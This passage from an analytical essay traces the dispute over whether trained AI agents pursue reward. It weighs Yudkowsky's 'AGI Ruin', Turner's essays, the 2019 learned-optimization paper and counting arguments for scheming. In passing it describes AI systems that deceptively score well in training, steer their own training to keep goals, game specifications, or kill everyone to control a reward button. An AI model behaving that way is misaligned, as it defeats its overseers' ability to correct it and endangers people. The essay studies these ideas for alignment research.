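If *d*ᵣ is 0.99 and *d*ₒ is 0.95, then lowering *r* from 0.5 to 0 reduces the total from 0.97 to 0.95. These numbers are made up, but Yudkowsky clearly considers both kinds of AI extremely dangerous, so convincing him that *r* is zero would change his total very little. A critic would have to show that *d*ₒ is much lower than Yudkowsky thinks, which requires something like the benign-shaping claim.

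Turner read item 18 correctly in his earlier comments on the list, where he summarized it as "Even if you solve inner alignment, you're still dead." By 2025 he had dropped the "even if."

Item 19 gives Turner more support. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows how to use rewards to make an AI care about particular things in the world. Insofar as current methods work at all, he wrote, on paper they only work for "aligning on known direct functions of sense data and reward functions". He thought a powerful AI that optimized any of these would be deadly, because its best plan would be to kill everyone and keep control of its reward button. This claim is conditional too, and in the same item he mentioned "whatever goal accidentally ends up being inner-optimized over", so he wasn't predicting that an AI would want reward. But he did think that if reward worked as designed, it would produce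 an agent that wanted reward or some pattern in its own sense data.

Turner disagrees. He thinks that when reward works as intended, the trash robot wants trash in the can. He also pointed out that, by Yudkowsky's standard, nobody knows how to make an AI care about its sense data or its reward either.

Item 19 therefore conflicts with the second sense of Turner's title, that a reward function isn't a kind of goal, but not with the first, that trained agents won't primarily value reward. Turner quotes another remark that shows Yudkowsky held this combination of views. Yudkowsky wrote that alignment would be easier if a loss function captured exactly what people want, but still not easy, "because outer optimization doesn't create good inner alignment". So he thought that a loss function should ideally represent the goal, but that training on it wouldn't instil the goal. Turner calls the first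 of these views a type error. He compares reward to the treats used to teach a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may give the first treat when the dog merely lifts its front paws. Lifted paws aren't what the trainer ultimately wants, but the treat is useful because of what it leads to.

Turner's charge is therefore wrong about what Yudkowsky predicted, but it has some force as a criticism of how Yudkowsky thought about reward. Item 16 shows that Yudkowsky held the non-reward claim by June 2022, but not that he thought about reward as Turner does.

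The list mocks a naive researcher who treats a loss function as a wish made to a genie. Turner also suspected that Yudkowsky privately believed something close to this himself. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with item 16, since a genie at least tries to grant the wish.

Their more important disagreement is about the goals that training does produce. In item 21, Yudkowsky argued that an AI's false beliefs get corrected because they lead to bad predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that happens to score well in training. He concluded that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will. Turner replied with the example of an AI that comes to care about bananas early in training. If it later stopped caring, there would be fewer bananas, so it has a reason to steer its own training to keep the goal. Turner called this argument reasonably strong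 but not airtight. It is about whether early goals last, and it doesn't show that they will be good, since a robot with a bad goal, such as wanting trash in red containers, would have the same reason to keep it. They could have this disagreement without mentioning reward-seeking.

### Was Turner's point already in the 2019 paper?

Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, commented on Turner's essay that its basic conceptual point was "entirely contained" in that paper. He asked Turner to say briefly what was different. He also admitted he was surprised that some people who had read the paper still believed in certain wireheading scenarios, so perhaps it hadn't conveyed everything he had in mind.

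Turner answered that he had made two points, and that the improbability of wireheading was only one of them. The other was that reward functions and utility functions are different types of thing, whereas the paper consistently calls reward an objective. Turner wrote that van Merwijk might have known the difference privately, but that he couldn't find it himself when he skimmed the paper, even though he knew what to look for.

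Van Merwijk then wrote two descriptions of reward and asked whether they differed. In both, reward affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations the model already performs, and it doesn't encode the model's goal. He called the reward function an objective function in one description and said it wasn't one in the other. Turner said using the word "objective" here was like calling a blue cake red.

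Van Merwijk was right that anyone who accepts the rest of the description should expect the same behaviour from a trained agent, whichever word they use. But the word may still affect how people reason. Turner complained that alignment theorists mostly asked which agents training would select for, and seldom asked what each update would strengthen. Someone who thinks about selection will take a reward-seeking trash robot seriously because it would score perfectly, while someone who thinks about updates will first ask whether the robot's network ever computed anything about the button. Turner guessed that many theorists thought about updates when they trained networks but forgot to when they theorized.

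Van Merwijk's best evidence was the paper's account of deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own goal scores well on purpose and training then reinforces the model along with that goal. He asked how anyone could make sense of this story without understanding that reward only reinforces what is already there. This is a good argument that the paper relied on the non-reward claim, which the paper also states outright. It is a weaker argument that the paper contained the other half of Turner's point, because a reader can follow the story while thinking of training as something that pursues an objective and gets fooled. Van Merwijk said that such language was only a metaphor, but a reader of the paper could easily take it literally.

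Van Merwijk described the insight they were arguing over in Turner's original words, as the idea that reinforcement learning reinforces "antecedent computations", meaning those that came before the reward. But in November 2022, Turner withdrew that as a general statement about policy gradient methods.

Turner said he would think his points were less novel, and that he had mainly used different terminology, if he found several comments by people he hadn't influenced that clearly explained, before his essay, how reward shapes an agent's computations. He remembered one such comment, by Wei Dai, from a few years earlier.

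This is a good test because anyone can check dates and wording, and older texts largely meet it. A commenter on Turner's essay quoted a 2019 report by Eric Drexler that has a section on why reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents. In current practice, Drexler wrote, rewards serve "not as sources of value to agents, but as signals that guide training". Ngo's 2020 series also described samples from an objective function as shaping an agent's motivations. When Ngo quoted the passage to him, Turner agreed with it but thought it put the case too mildly to correct the mistakes he was seeing. Neither text is a forum comment, but both stated the point plainly before Turner's essay. They show that the idea wasn't new in 2022, though not how many researchers had absorbed it.

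Later in the thread, Turner reported that he had reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, the informal essay by van Merwijk's co-author Mikulik, and was "pleasantly surprised by its treatment, as well as the hedges". He now thought it more likely that at least some thinkers had understood these points, although he had also made "a lot of downward updates for other reasons". His concession did not extend to most thinkers, and it was based on Mikulik's essay rather than the paper van Merwijk was defending.

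Van Merwijk thought that the exchange fitted a common pattern. One person explains an idea. A second doesn't understand it, later works it out independently, and decides that the first explanation never contained it. Then a third person does the same to the second. He cast Turner as the second person, and noted that by Turner's account people were still making the mistake after hearing his explanation. The experience of one reviewer of *Reward is not the optimization target* fits this pattern. The reviewer had first met the idea through the 2019 paper and popular accounts of it, and could "parrot back" terms such as "base optimizer", but understood it only after reading Turner.

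In the same discussion, Hubinger made the much broader claim that most serious alignment researchers understood the distinction by 2022. Turner responded by citing private correspondence. A senior researcher had explicitly made the mistake when asked what a particular training scenario would produce, and later acknowledged it. Another respected researcher had apparently made the same mistake some time after discussing the essay with Turner. Turner said that experiences like these mattered more to him than who had said what in old posts, because he still had to explain the point every week.

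He was right for the purpose of deciding whether to keep explaining. But a few slips could occur even if most researchers understood the point. They also aren't evidence of what a paper contained three years earlier, and other people can't check them. The same goes for van Merwijk's statement that he had long been correcting people about wireheading in conversation.

### From "agents need not want reward" to optimism

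Critics of AI risk arguments can also draw conclusions about one claim from evidence about another. In his 2022 essay, Turner advised readers to treat any reasoning derived from the premise that trained agents optimize reward as suspect until someone had supported it in another way. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that he had undone the updates he once made on weak arguments and was "now more optimistic". Getting from the claim that trained agents do not maximize reward to optimism requires both discounting the arguments that assumed they do and lowering one's estimate of the risk, and neither step follows automatically.

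Ngo objected to the first. He wrote that Turner's advice assumed other people had been using the premise in the mistaken way. Ngo said he had once done so himself but thought fewer people had than Turner expected. He suggested looking first for ways their statements were consistent with Turner's insight. He also asked whether the essay led to any specific disagreement with a threat model that Ajeya Cotra, another AI risk researcher, had recently published. Turner replied that he had considered combing through Cotra's post for errors but had decided it was better to offer a new way of thinking than to tell people what they had been doing wrong. This was tactful, but it meant he gave no examples to support a serious charge.

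When Turner did give an example, he cited *Reward is enough*, the 2021 paper on reward and general intelligence, as proof that professional researchers didn't understand the point. He said he had searched for 15 minutes without finding anyone who objected to it. Ngo answered that reward could be enough to drive intelligent behaviour whether or not the trained system wants it. He compared Turner to someone who learns that humans don't pursue genetic fitness and concludes that biologists are confused when they describe evolution as optimizing for it. Turner checked the paper again, found he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally retracted his comment. He admitted he wasn't trying hard enough to interpret other people favourably, though he still believed Sutton and his co-authors were missing the key points.

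Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, questioned the non-reward claim itself. He agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything. But he wrote that developers use gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward. Once a system understands the world well, he argued, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task. He therefore expected training to favour choosing actions for reward over time. When someone suggested that an agent might never explore enough to discover this, Christiano replied that reward would still have to match task completion perfectly in practice for training to produce an agent that cared about the task. He considered that an extremely strong condition. He also thought that humans were weak evidence for Turner's view, because human brains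 seem to do a lot besides search for reward.

Christiano argued that training would select for reward-seeking, rather than inferring it from the definition of reinforcement learning. The 2026 tests of OpenAI's o3 fit his expectation better than Turner's. In Turner's advice, "suspect" could mean that a premise needs support, which Christiano had given, or that it is probably false, which doesn't follow from other people having assumed it without argument.

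In another part of the 2022 discussion, the two sides seemed to have swapped positions. Ngo, who worried about AI risk, defended a modest form of benign shaping, while Turner, the critic, stressed how hard the results of training are to predict. Ngo argued that improving reward functions is one of the few ways developers have to move an agent towards good thinking. Turner said that he had "relatively little idea" how to do this, because he didn't know how rewards translate into what an agent thinks. Ngo replied that nobody needs the full translation to suspect that rewarding lies produces less honest agents. Turner accepted this common-sense version, but not the more ambitious claim he thought Ngo had started with. Someone this uncertain about how rewards shape an agent's thinking can't get much reassurance from the fact that agents don't want reward.

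In his 2024 essay, Turner was pointing out invalid arguments and undoing any confidence they had produced. He said at the start that he was "not putting forward a positive argument for alignment being easy". Besides Bostrom's passage on reward, he mainly criticized a counting argument for scheming. The argument is roughly that many goals would lead an AI to behave well in training for its own purposes, while only a few would make it behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a schemer. In a passage that Turner quotes, Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Of the functions that fit a set of worked additions, vastly more get all other sums wrong than get them right. Yet networks trained on such sets do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

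This is a strong reply to anyone who counts functions, but it has nothing to do with reward, because the counting argument is about learned proxies. If Turner's essay leaves a reader less worried about scheming, its criticism of the proxy claim persuaded them, not the non-reward claim.

How much less worried the reader should be depends on how much weight the argument had carried. If someone once took it to multiply the odds of scheming by *k*, then dropping it means dividing by *k*:

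$$\text{new odds} = \frac{\text{old odds}}{k}$$

Suppose three people each put the probability of scheming at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. The first multiplied their odds by 20 because of the counting argument, so without it they should drop to about 17%. The second only doubled their odds because of it, so they should drop to about 67%. The third never used the argument and should stay at 80%.

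One commenter on the essay was close to the third case. Turner had written that without the counting argument the probability of scheming "plummets substantially", and the commenter thought this was true only for someone whose high confidence in scheming had rested almost entirely on that argument. The commenter's own worry came mostly from an intuition that scheming would be useful for many goals. The commenter also felt that the essay's tone was in tension with its disclaimer. Another reader couldn't find where Turner explained why his starting probability was so low. Turner's "more optimistic" fairly describes how his own views changed, but it gives other people a reason for optimism only if they had made the same mistakes.

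### Which texts contain which claim

The table below shows how the main texts relate to the three claims. "Implied" means that the author's argument depends on the claim or leads to it. "Absent" means only that the claim doesn't appear in the text, and the author may well have believed it. "Contradicted" means that the claim and what the author wrote can't both be true of the same system.

| Text | What it is about | Non-reward | Proxy | Benign shaping |
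|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Mainly an AI with designed goals | Stated | Implied, for bred AIs | Absent |
| Yudkowsky, smiley-face emails and *Magical Categories* (2006 to 2008) | An AI reinforced by human happiness | Absent | Implied | Absent |
| Yudkowsky, *Adaptation-Executers* (2007) | Evolved animals | Implied | Implied | Absent |
| Dewey (2011), if he meant trained systems | Agents based on reinforcement learning | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
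| Ring and Orseau (2011) | Idealized designed agents | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Bostrom on reinforcement learning (2014) | Systems that predict their own reward | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Hubinger and colleagues (2019) | Trained networks that are optimizers | Stated | Stated in part | Absent |
| Mikulik, *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) | Trained networks that are optimizers | Stated | Implied | Absent |
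| Ngo (2020) | Trained networks | Stated | Implied | Absent, except as a hope |
| Yudkowsky, "AGI Ruin" (June 2022) | Trained networks | Stated | Stated | Contradicted |
| Turner's essay on reward (July 2022) | Policy gradient agents | Stated | Implied | Implied |
| Pope, Turner and colleagues on shard theory (2022) | People and trained networks | Implied | Contradicted in part | Stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Trained networks | Stated | Stated | Contradicted |

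Some of these entries are judgment calls. Hubinger and colleagues are marked "stated in part" because they described learned proxies in detail without insisting that nobody could predict them. Bostrom's three contradictions come only from what he wrote about reinforcement learning, and the rest of his book would get different marks. In those passages the agent has a fixed goal of maximizing reward, which rules out both a learned proxy and a goal the trainers wanted.

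### Rules for settling these disputes

People who want to know whether someone "always held" a view first have to say which of the three claims they mean. After that, four rules would have prevented most of the mistakes in these exchanges:

- Use evidence from before the dispute, and don't stretch it further back than its own date. "AGI Ruin" shows what Yudkowsky thought in June 2022, but not how long he had thought it. A recollection that someone posts after the dispute has begun is weaker evidence than a text from before it.
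- Ask what type of system the author had in mind.
- Look for an "if". When an author writes that an AI would be deadly if it wanted reward, find out whether the author thinks that it will. It also helps to delete the passage and see whether the main conclusion survives. Without items 18 to 20, Yudkowsky's list still contains an argument for doom from learned proxies.
- Keep what people published separate from what they understood. Van Merwijk can be right that he and his co-authors understood a point, and Turner can be right that he couldn't find it in their paper.

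The same rules apply to critics. Turner's 2025 description of "AGI Ruin" breaks the rule about conditionals. His stories about unnamed senior researchers are private evidence and deserve no more weight than van Merwijk's private evidence.

The rule about types of system matters most for anyone who cites Turner's 2024 essay as grounds for optimism. He limited the essay's claims to language models that developers pretrain and then adjust lightly with human feedback, and he excluded systems that people train to act as autonomous agents. A commenter asked him about training powerful AIs for a very long time with rewards based on outcomes, until they learned to pursue goals in all kinds of circumstances. Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea", though it wasn't obvious to him that it would lead to doom by default. Developers have since moved in that direction by doing much more reinforcement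 learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

In a footnote "to stave off revisionism", Turner insisted that people had not "always known" that the real danger lay in training language models through competitive self-play or in turning them into agents that carry out long tasks. He is almost certainly right about those methods, since in 2014 there were no such models to apply them to. But the general worry about systems that learn by acting in the world and receiving reward is much older, and it appears in the passage by Bostrom that Turner attacks in the same essay.

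A smaller dispute of the same kind followed the essay. Hubinger said that his own counting arguments had "always" been about a network's possible parameter settings, or about a mathematical way of favoring simpler programs, and never about functions. Turner didn't believe the first was possible, because Hubinger agreed that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to count in it. That is a good objection to the argument, but it doesn't show what Hubinger had meant, since people can intend an argument they can't carry out. A commenter noted that people who made counting arguments generally denied counting functions, but allowed that some of them might be rationalizing after the fact. Earlier talks and papers could settle what they had meant.

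Turner has also made an "always" claim about himself. He says that his 2022 essay was never about specification gaming. The essay's definition of a reward optimizer, which depends on a choice between reward and the task, is public evidence for this from before the dispute. As indirect evidence, he also offered an exchange with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who complained some time after the essay appeared that Turner's plan for training an AI to value diamonds didn't explain why the AI wouldn't game its specification. Turner answered without citing the essay, although he is known for citing it constantly. He may have left it out because he thought it was about something else, but people omit citations for many reasons.

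Turner's defence, posted on LessWrong as *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, also depends on a clear distinction between gaming a specification and pursuing reward. One reader there tried to apply the distinction to a task of making a function return a low value. The reader thought that exploiting the function looked more like pursuing the reward but could also be called gaming the specification, and suspected that the distinction "might not be very natural". The 2022 definition doesn't help in cases like this, where the score is the whole task, because the AI never has to choose between the score and the task.
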